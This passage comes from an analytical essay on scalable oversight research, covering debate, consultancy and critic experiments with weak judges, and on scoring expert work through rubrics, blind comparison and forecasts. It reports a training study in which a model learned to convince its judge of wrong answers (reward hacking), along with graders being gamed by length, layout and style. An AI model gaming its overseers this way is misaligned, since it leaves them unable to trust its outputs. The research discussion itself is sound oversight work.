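A run with exact-answer questions could go as follows (the numbers are invented). The experimenter collects 100 economics problems like the duopoly problem and checks that they suit the design. Non-economists working alone solve 10 of them, the model alone solves 60, and economists solve nearly all. New participants then get the problems and a chat window, but no textbook, web access or answer key.

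On the duopoly problem, the model first answers 45. The participant restarts the conversation, asks again and gets 30. She doesn't know which to believe, so she asks how much a firm should produce if its rival produces 45. The model answers 22.5. Since the two firms are identical, she sees that 45 can't be right for both. She asks the same question with 30, gets 30 back, and submits it with a stated confidence of 80%. The grader finds that it matches the key.

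Suppose participants get 72 of the 100 problems right. This is far more than the 10 they would solve alone, but they could have got 60 by copying the model. The evidence of oversight is the 12 above that, which might come from keeping 57 of the model's 60 correct answers and fixing 15 of its 40 wrong ones. Stated confidence also matters, because participants who are 95% sure on average but right only 72% of the time can't tell which answers to rely on.

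### Where the exact-answer format gets in the way

The participant could test 30 in the duopoly formula, but she couldn't tell whether a 59-digit answer to a FrontierMath problem was right just by looking at it. She would have to inspect the reasoning, which the answer key doesn't cover. If she accepted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer of 9 for the number of stable graphs of genus 3, she would earn the point even if she also believed the false formula that came with it.

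Exact-answer sets are also harder to use with debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Multiple-choice questions already include a wrong answer for one debater to defend, but exact-answer questions come with only the right answer, so someone has to produce a wrong one.

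Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem and ran them. They used a program that returned the stored answer for the correct side of the debate, and one that returned a different answer for the wrong side. The wrong answers are therefore mistakes that a model really makes, but they become rarer as models improve. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will get all 32 right only 3% of the time. At 99%, it will do so 72% of the time, which leaves no wrong answer to debate. For PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, they instead took the correct argument and negated its statements, changing "is" to "is not". This method always produces a rival argument, but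 the argument isn't always tempting.

The choice of rival answer can decide the result of a debate experiment. In the duopoly example, a debater can make a decent case for 45, the monopolist's output, but not for 31. An experiment that mostly used rival answers like 31 would make debate look better than it is. Naming any rival answer also brings back the answer options that exact-answer tests are meant to remove, because the judge then has an even chance of guessing right and can put both numbers into the formula.

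### The early experiments

Most of the early experiments avoided these difficulties by using questions that already had answer options. Bowman and colleagues used MMLU and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was not enough to read the story, so they had to rely on a model with 52 billion parameters. Each result for participants comes from four people answering 100 questions.

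| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores by about 10 points or more. But their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. On the 84 MMLU questions where the vote gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, only 81% of the answers were right. Some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

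The design also made the task easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a main difficulty of oversight, which is recognising a reliable method without such feedback. They also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well unaided. One useful strategy, asking the model about each option separately as a true-or-false question, was possible only because participants had a list of options. On QuALITY, participants found the model less helpful for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, than for questions of fact.

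GPQA, from 2023, showed a wider gap between experts and non-experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote its 448 questions so that a web search would not answer them. On this full set, non-experts scored 34%, spending over 30 minutes on average, and experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. GPQA Diamond keeps only the questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it also removes every question on which the two experts disagreed.

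Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created the gap by hiding information from the judge. Two models read a QuALITY story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations, which a program checked against the text. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Making the models more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in debate but reduced it in consultancy.

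This is one of the best results for debate, but it depended on favourable questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. The checked quotations may also account for much of the result. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in one of Khan's tests, quotations alone helped more than quotations and arguments together. A program could check those quotations, but no program could check a doctor's claim that a patient should fear a stroke more than a bleed.

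Kenton and colleagues then tried debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions each and models as judges throughout.

| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the debaters can read the source text (such as QuALITY) | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Judge sees everything the debaters see (such as MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K) | Better | Small gain or none; worse with the weakest judge and with one as strong as the debaters |
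| Questions with images | Better | No significant difference |

Debate therefore helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge didn't have. Its wins over consultancy mean less than they seem to, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to improve on. But consultancy also did badly when the consultant could choose its answer, because judges were about as likely to be convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one.

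Like Khan's team, Kenton and colleagues dropped MMLU's business ethics questions because they lacked clearly right and wrong answers. Some of the questions they kept were still ambiguous. They examined 12 TruthfulQA debates in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 6 of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its side. Lawyers also argue for the reading that suits their side, and often neither reading is dishonest.

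### Contested claims and missing keys

Later experiments used questions closer to disputed subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Of the judges who began with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

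The public disputed these claims, but the researchers could mark the answers because the claims came with labels that experts had checked against journal articles. They also kept only claims that reliable sources could verify. The study is therefore good evidence that debate can help people with strong prior beliefs, but it doesn't show what happens when experts disagree.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, with a true and a false statement written by hand for each question. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Weaker models gained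 much less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

The study also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to a related question. After a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, judges might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debates and 58.4% after. Chance could easily explain the increase, which Carro and colleagues describe as transfer. The percentages fit 45 and 52 correct answers out of 89, and the reported p-value is 1.0. The result is therefore little evidence of transfer, even between questions that had answer keys and concerned the same topic.

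Two other experiments use a critic, so they don't need an invented rival answer. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes an answer, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges. The tasks were programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the response must match a stored grid exactly. Compared with consultancy, the critic made judges better at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that this would carry over to fields without automatic checks.

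Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a critic while training a model on problems similar to those in AIME. The model's reward was the verdict of a weaker judge, which assessed only whether the final answer was correct, not the reasoning. Neither the judge nor the debate training used the answer key, which served only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up. Training directly on the key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because without a key nobody can see when to stop training.

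The researchers also had to limit the length of the criticisms. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won nearly every exchange, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers could tell from the answer key that the critic was also winning against correct solutions. In a field without answer keys, they might have concluded that most of the solutions were bad.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models debate subjective questions, which have no answer key. Models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they already believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs got higher ratings for quality. These findings are useful for understanding persuasion, but with no right answers to compare with, they can't show whether the debates led the judge to better conclusions.

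Evidence from ordinary use can't fill the gap yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### From questions with a key to questions without one

The case for relying on these experiments in judgment-heavy domains can be put as a short argument:

1. The method helped overseers on questions with a key.
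2. Questions without a key resemble them in the ways that matter.
3. So the method will help overseers on questions without a key.

There is fair evidence for the opening premise where the overseers are people. Assistance improved human accuracy in all four experiments that tested it. Bowman's participants chatted with a model, while the other three teams used debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments on debate do not generalise to other methods of oversight, so each method needs its own test. Results may also change as the gap between overseer and model widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied debate and three other oversight games, and in all of them oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

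The premise about resemblance is harder to defend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss using AI for AI safety research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success can be verified and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, because training a model to win human approval then teaches it to make the mistakes people miss.

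Many oversight methods break a hard question into easier ones. The duopoly question divides into finding the formula, seeing that both firms make the same amount, and solving for q. If each step is right, so is the answer. The merger question divides too, into prices, costs and gains to buyers, but one of the pieces is which standard to apply, which is what the original dispute was about. Bowkis and colleagues expect some pieces of fuzzy tasks to remain fuzzy and consider it an open question how often the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

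Combining the pieces can also go wrong. Suppose three studies support the merger and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If all three rely on the firms' own cost estimates, it could be close to 20%. A supervisor could check every study correctly and still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods have no good way to handle such shared errors.

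An overseer can sometimes also work backwards from a proposed answer, as the participant did with 30. Elasky's critics gave judges similar things to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. A critic of the merger advice could point out an arithmetic error, but could offer no such check to show that buyers matter more than owners. Even when a question has an answer key, though, an overseer may not be able to check a proposed answer this way, as FrontierMath's answers show.

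The two kinds of question differ most in how far experts agree on the answers. GPQA Diamond and Khan's QuALITY questions were filtered for agreement, and Kenton's team dropped business ethics because it lacked that agreement. The theory behind debate has a similar limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal guarantees for debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If two economists judge the same piece of the merger differently, a debate with such a guarantee could reach either verdict, depending on which of them is the judge.

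Finally, the experiments gave much faster feedback than most overseers get. Bowman's participants learned the answer at once, and a team with an answer key can compare versions of a method in an afternoon. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has often survived poor individual judgments because later work corrected them, but that such correction works less well in psychology than in physics, where hypotheses are easier to test. A doctor who recommends an anticoagulant may wait years to learn whether the patient has a stroke, and one patient's outcome can't show whether the advice was good.

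Some parts of judgment-heavy work resemble exact-answer questions more closely than others. If a model recommends the full dose of apixaban for the 82-year-old woman, a critic can point to the rule that halves it, and a supervisor can look it up. Experiments on keyed questions are decent evidence that debate would help with errors like this one, but much weaker evidence that it would help the supervisor decide whether to accept the risk of another bleed.

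### Does hiding the key make the test realistic?

A defender of these experiments can reply that the overseer never sees the answer key. To her, a GPQA question is as open as the merger, because she has only a capable model, its arguments and her own limited knowledge. Kenton and colleagues make a similar case for their 2026 training study. They kept the key out of training to model situations where no key exists, such as open-ended research and trade-offs between values.

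A confident falsehood can mislead participants just as it could in real work, so having an answer key for the questions doesn't make their job easy. The experimenter can use the key to count how often they are misled.

But even with the key hidden, the overseer gets only questions that have one, and those are probably easier to oversee than others. A question has a trusted key because somebody could settle it by calculating, looking at a text or getting experts to agree. So some consideration would usually decide the matter if it came up, and debate works by giving one side a reason to bring it up. With the merger, both sides could present every relevant fact and the judge might still have no decisive reason to prefer either.

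An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose that 80% of keyed questions but only 20% of unkeyed ones contain a decisive point that an overseer could check once someone raised it. Suppose also that an all-knowing observer could tell whether an overseer reached the verdict the evidence best supports on an unkeyed question. The table gives two possible effects of the same method, in percentage points of accuracy.

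| | Effect where there is a decisive point | Effect where there is none | Keyed questions overall | Unkeyed questions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +15 | +10 | +14 | +11 |
| Case B | +20 | −10 | +14 | −4 |

In case A, the arguments help whether or not there is something decisive to find. In case B, they help more when there is, but otherwise they lead overseers to abandon sound first impressions. Both cases show the same 14-point gain on keyed questions (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 in case A and 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 in case B). On unkeyed questions, the method gains 11 points in case A and loses 4 in case B. Losses like those in case B are plausible, since in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the strongest judge did worse on some tasks after a debate than when it answered alone.

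An experimenter could learn which case is more likely by reporting results separately for the keyed questions that have no decisive point. With 100 judgments per condition, only 20 concern such questions, and the margin of error on the difference between conditions is about 30 points. With 200 judgments on these questions per condition, it falls to about 10 points, enough to tell a gain of 10 from a loss of 10. These questions are hard to find because filters for unanimous, unambiguous answers tend to remove them. Researchers would have to keep some on purpose and accept a less reliable answer key.

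Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other sources of questions. One is work that specialists can judge easily and other people can't, with the specialists' evaluation as the standard. This brings experts back into sandwiching and takes up their time, and where they disagree, people still have to agree on a marking scheme, such as a rubric. The other is research that scientists finished after a model's training data ends. A participant would get the evidence available before the result came in and decide, with the model's help, what it showed. Nineteenth-century physicists were in this position with the luminiferous aether, a substance they widely believed carried light waves until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Settled research questions are a selected sample too, but experts disagreed or were wrong about at least some of them before they were settled.

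## Ways of scoring work that has no single answer

Researchers have to turn expert judgment into scores when they test models, or methods of overseeing them, on questions without an answer key. They can set the criteria in advance, ask professionals to compare finished work, use judges who already assess people, or wait until events settle the question.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric splits one large judgment into many small ones. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to score 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. In one task, the model must write an investment memo on IFFIm, a body that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets. The model must explain how IFFIm works, assess whether it has succeeded, and judge whether the same approach could work for other causes.

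Each task took one professional 10 to 20 hours, including the rubric and the marking of three sample responses. The author wrote 15 to 60 criteria, justified each one, and rated its importance from 1 ("additional") to 4 ("critical"). Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. A grader then answers yes or no for each criterion, such as whether the memo states that breaching IFFIm's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

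(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

An invented rubric for the essay on the duopolists' merger might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the price after the merger as 70 | 4 | Find a number |
| Gives the combined gain after the merger as 3,750 | 3 | Find a number |
| Says that the verdict depends on how much the owners' profits should count | 4 | Find a statement |
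| Defends its choice of standard against a serious objection | 4 | Judge an argument |
| Is clearly written | 1 | Judge the style |

An essay that recommends a decision without defending it could still earn 12 of the 16 points, or 75%. For the price, the combined gain and the point about profits, the grader only checks whether the essay contains a stored answer, as in answer matching. A rubric therefore still uses exact answers for individual criteria. It accepts more kinds of work than a single exact answer would, since essays for and against the merger can both get full marks. But the rubric's author decides in advance which considerations matter and how much, so a good point that the author did not foresee earns nothing.

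ProfBench classifies 62.9% of its criteria as reasoning. One published example in this category can be met with a single sentence, since it only requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments.

Experts agreed closely on the marking. When two more experts re-marked 1,127 pairs of responses and criteria, Fleiss' κ, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.912. But they were applying criteria that someone else had chosen, so the figure measures whether experts agree that a memo mentions the liquidity policy, not whether another banker would have included the policy in the rubric.

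Model graders made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed, so a grader can't do well by marking every criterion as met. The grader they adopted scored 78.7% overall, ranging from 69% in chemistry to almost 90% in physics. Many of its errors cancelled out, and the overall scores it gave three models were within 1.3 points of those based on human marks. Using it to mark the public half of the benchmark costs only about $0.70. GPT-5 scored highest at writing the reports in 2025, with 65.9% overall, 49.3% in physics and 80.0% in consulting.

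Longer responses have more chances to mention something on the grading list. This had little effect on ProfBench, where making GPT-5's reports about a third longer raised its score by 1.1 points. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, adjusts its scores for length because of concern about this effect.

### Rubrics in medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to conversations about health. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), so a response can lose points for what it says as well as for what it omits. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 12,218 described content to avoid.

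Physicians wrote many of HealthBench's criteria for one particular conversation each, but 34 general criteria apply to many conversations. One of these is that the response contains no factual errors. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 5,105 cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1, the model HealthBench uses as its grader, had judged a response's factual accuracy. In 451 cases both clinicians judged the response inaccurate, and GPT-4.1 accepted 246 of those responses (55%) as accurate. The criterion supplies no fact to compare the response with, so GPT-4.1 was effectively judging without an answer key, and it accepted too much, as judges without a key usually do.

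More specific criteria avoid this problem, but the people writing them need a source for the specifics. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria for grading the replies. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions followed a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies have found that doctors' care follows guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because their training is outdated, but they also do so to suit a particular patient.

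Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, heart failure and swollen feet, who often did not take her medicines. Her doctor realised that diltiazem, one of her heart drugs, was causing the swelling, and that furosemide, which she took for the swelling, was lowering her potassium. The doctor stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and cut the number of pills. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines, instead recommended more furosemide and additional drugs. A rubric drawn from the same guidelines could give OpenEvidence's plan the higher mark.

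Test makers can check what a model does as well as what it writes. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, in which a model works on 100 cases in a simulated medical records system. A program checks whether the model has changed the patient's record correctly, and a rubric covers its reasoning and notes. A run counts as a success only if it passes both.

### The same sciences in two formats

OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, scores some questions by exact answer and others by rubric. Forty-two former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote short-answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). Another 45 scientists wrote research tasks that would take at least three to five hours, each with a 10-point rubric. The published set has 100 olympiad questions and 60 research tasks. A response to a research task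 counts as a success if it earns at least 7 points.

GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of it on the olympiad questions, and GPT-5 matched it on the research tasks. These launch results still show how far one model's scores on the two formats can differ, though much stronger models have come out since.

Part of the gap comes from the pass mark. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items, and a model meets each with an independent probability of 54%. It will earn 5.4 points on average, but reach the pass mark of 7 only about a quarter of the time. A model could therefore score 25% while doing more than half of the work correctly. The research tasks are also longer and cover different material, so the 52-point difference does not measure the effect of the format.

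The research tasks are divided equally among physics, chemistry and biology, but the olympiad questions lean toward physics and chemistry. Wang and colleagues say this is because it is easier in those subjects to write questions whose answers are verifiable numbers and expressions. By their account, the need for a checkable answer affected coverage even within natural science. The lean remained even though they allowed short phrases as answers in biology.

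The research rubrics also rely on stored answers. In a task on plasma waves, one item requires the model to limit its analysis to two harmonics, and another requires a specific formula. Wang and colleagues report no meaningful difference between model judges and people using the rubrics. They acknowledge that rubric grading is less objective than comparing two expressions, so they gave each research task at least two independent reviews, compared with one for each olympiad question.

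These tasks don't require a model to propose a research question or do laboratory work. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) points out that FrontierScience tasks, like FrontierMath's short-answer problems, are written when the expected result is already available. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which has physicists turn their own projects into tasks and write the rubrics, adds that FrontierScience does not grade how a model uses the literature or writes up its findings.

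### Blind comparison by professionals

Graders can also compare two pieces of work without a list of criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accountancy and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck, and the average task takes a person about seven hours.

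For 220 of the tasks, people in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the benchmark launched in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of the time.

Two economists judging memos on the merger would not have to agree in advance on whether owners' profits should count. They could read two memos that reach opposite verdicts and say which one they would rather send to the authority. This is closer to how a manager judges a colleague's work, and it allows for arguments that no rubric's author would have thought of. But an economist may prefer a memo just because it shares her view.

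Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured the agreement between two graders as the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automatic grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with them 66% of the time. Two people who picked winners by tossing a coin would reach 50%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The automatic grader also did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own work.

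*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used only models to judge work on GDPval tasks, and gave them the rubrics. Three judge models agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, though by a different measure of agreement. They may agree because they judge well, or because they were trained in similar ways and favor similar work.

Human comparison is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and each took over an hour on average. If every comparison is done separately, testing one model on 220 tasks takes about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

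The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Appearance also counts. Claude did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Judging appearance is reasonable for a slide deck, but a developer could raise a model's win rate by improving its layouts without changing its advice.

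A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are, because a dull memo and a wrong diagnosis each count as one loss. When other experts reviewed tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if used. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better after all.

GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on confidential personal data, or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. It also gives the model exact instructions. In a separate experiment with the instructions cut to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context.

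### Judges who already assess people

Besides the mathematical olympiad, law reviews and story contests, Epoch AI's May 2026 essay suggests that AI systems could compete for best-paper awards at machine learning conferences. According to the essay, tests scored by existing judges would probably be messier than current benchmarks but in many ways more informative.

The olympiad's judges award up to seven points for each problem, with partial credit for incomplete proofs, but there are only six new problems a year. If a system solves five of them, its true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

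Peer review covers far more subjects, but its verdicts vary more. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Both rejected most papers, so these disagreements meant that each turned down more than half of the papers the other accepted. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI system can do publishable research.

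Student editors choose the articles at most American law reviews, and they often know who the author is and where the author works. If they knew that an AI system had written an article, they might count that against it, and submitting the article under a person's name would mislead them. Fiction contests usually hide authors' names, but their judges choose a story they like, and next year's judges may like something else.

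Models can also submit much more than people can. If each story has an independent 1% chance of winning some contest, a developer who enters 300 stories has a 95% chance of at least one win. A win therefore means little unless the developer reports every entry. The judges, many of them volunteers, would also have to read all those stories.

The essay also welcomes CRUX, a group of researchers who evaluate AI systems in real settings where nobody can specify success neatly or grade it automatically. CRUX has collected earlier one-off experiments of this kind. In one, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to get AI to do his job, including rebuilding the interactive web page for an economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset. Such case studies can show in detail where a system went wrong, but they have no common scale, so they are of little use for ranking models.

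### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions need judgment today but will have an answer later. For example, an economist could forecast whether a product's price will be at least 10% higher two years after a merger. The economist has to weigh incomplete evidence and cannot look up the answer, because it does not exist yet.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of p gets a penalty of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

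q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the (p − q)² part, which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore worsens the forecaster's score on average.

It takes many questions to detect a small difference in forecasting skill. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, while chance typically moves the difference on a single question by about nine times as much. The advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. A fair comparison also has to give both forecasters the same questions, since they could otherwise choose different ones.

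Similarly, a model can read a published study and predict whether other researchers will get the same result when they repeat it. This tests whether the model can tell strong evidence from weak, which is a large part of judgment in psychology and medicine. But people may disagree about whether a result has replicated, so someone has to choose the standard before the results come in. When the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies, 36% of the replications were statistically significant, the researchers judged that 39% had succeeded, and 47% of the original effects fell within the replication's margin of error.

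In medicine, a model's treatment advice can be scored against what later happens to patients. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on real treatment outcomes from trials and patient databases, instead of treating guidelines and expert opinion as the truth. They looked at 789 published evaluations of language models that at least nominally involved treatment planning, out of 4,609 clinical evaluations. In 702 of the 789, the standard for a correct answer had no connection to patient outcomes.

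A patient's outcome can also correct a document. In a published case, doctors gave a woman with recurring inflammation of the pancreas a drug called ivacaftor, and the condition cleared up. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question whose best answer is that the drug is effective, with low certainty. When they had Gemini check the options against the drug's official label, as the makers of one benchmark had done, it accepted "ineffective" as correct. It chose the right answer once they gave it the case report. One recovery can't prove that the drug worked, because the patient might have recovered without it.

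Randomised trials reduce this problem for groups of patients. A trial could show how many strokes and serious bleeds to expect among 1,000 women like the 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, with and without an anticoagulant. Graders could then score a model's estimates against the results, though these wouldn't show how she should weigh a stroke against a bleed.

Forecasting still needs an answer key, but the answers come later. Someone has to write each question so that it has one clear outcome, so it is easier to ask what the price will be after a merger than whether approving the merger was right.

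### How the methods compare

The delays in this table are rough estimates for one round of testing once the tasks exist.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Grader agreement | Room for gaming | Fields reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rubrics (ProfBench, HealthBench) | 10–20 expert hours to make each ProfBench task, then very little | Hours | κ of 0.912 on ProfBench; physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases | Mentioning everything a rubric might list | Science, finance, consulting, medicine |
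| Short answers alongside rubrics (FrontierScience) | Expert writing and review, then little | Hours | Makers report no meaningful difference between model and human marks | Little on short answers; as above on rubrics | Physics, chemistry, biology |
| Blind comparison (GDPval) | Over an hour of a professional's time per comparison | Weeks | 71% between people; 66% between people and the automatic grader | Attractive layout, recognisable style | Computer-based work in 44 occupations |
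| Existing judges | Low for the tester, higher for the judges | Days to months | Two NeurIPS committees differed on 26% of papers | Sending in many entries | Mathematics, research, legal writing, fiction |
| Later outcomes | Low for public events, high for trials and replications | Months to years | High if the question says how to settle it | Choosing easy questions, finding old results | Events, treatments, experiments |

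Rubrics are the only one of these methods that a developer could run every week on work that depends heavily on judgment, which probably explains their popularity. They also require the most decisions in advance about what counts as good work. A sensible compromise would be to use rubrics for routine testing and occasionally compare their rankings with blind judgments or outcomes.

### Whether disagreement makes the scores unreliable

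One objection to all these scores is that they depend on who does the marking. HealthBench provides the best data on how much experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders.

Such disagreement also occurs outside AI tests. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time for one borderline condition. Exact-answer tests have the same problem, as the disputes over HLE's answers show.

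Disagreement between graders also affects an average less than a single mark. Suppose that a GDPval grader has probability r of picking the work that most of the profession would prefer, and that there are no ties. Two graders then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 71% if r is about 0.82. The majority of three such graders would pick the profession's choice about 92% of the time. Averaging over 220 tasks reduces random error further, so the choice of graders would be unlikely to explain a large difference between two models.

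This works only if the profession shares a preference, which it may not about the merger, and if the graders' errors are independent. If all graders like confident writing, adding more graders makes the score more stable but not more accurate.

Kaul and Khurshid show that agreement alone establishes little about how often graders are right. In the 5,105 cases about factual accuracy, GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Yet the same marks could arise if GPT-4.1 was right 66% of the time and the clinicians about 88%, or if GPT-4.1 was always right and the clinicians were right 78.5% of the time. Both are extremes, but only evidence from outside the marks could rule them out.

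Some causes of the disagreement can be fixed. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Writers of medical tests could therefore reduce disagreement by giving more details about the patient, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation.

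Doctors can agree on how to score a response even when they disagree on the hard medical question it addresses. HealthBench's criteria often concern how a response handles uncertainty, such as whether it hedges appropriately. Two doctors who would treat the 82-year-old woman differently can still agree that a response admits there are two reasonable options, because that judgment doesn't depend on which treatment they would choose.

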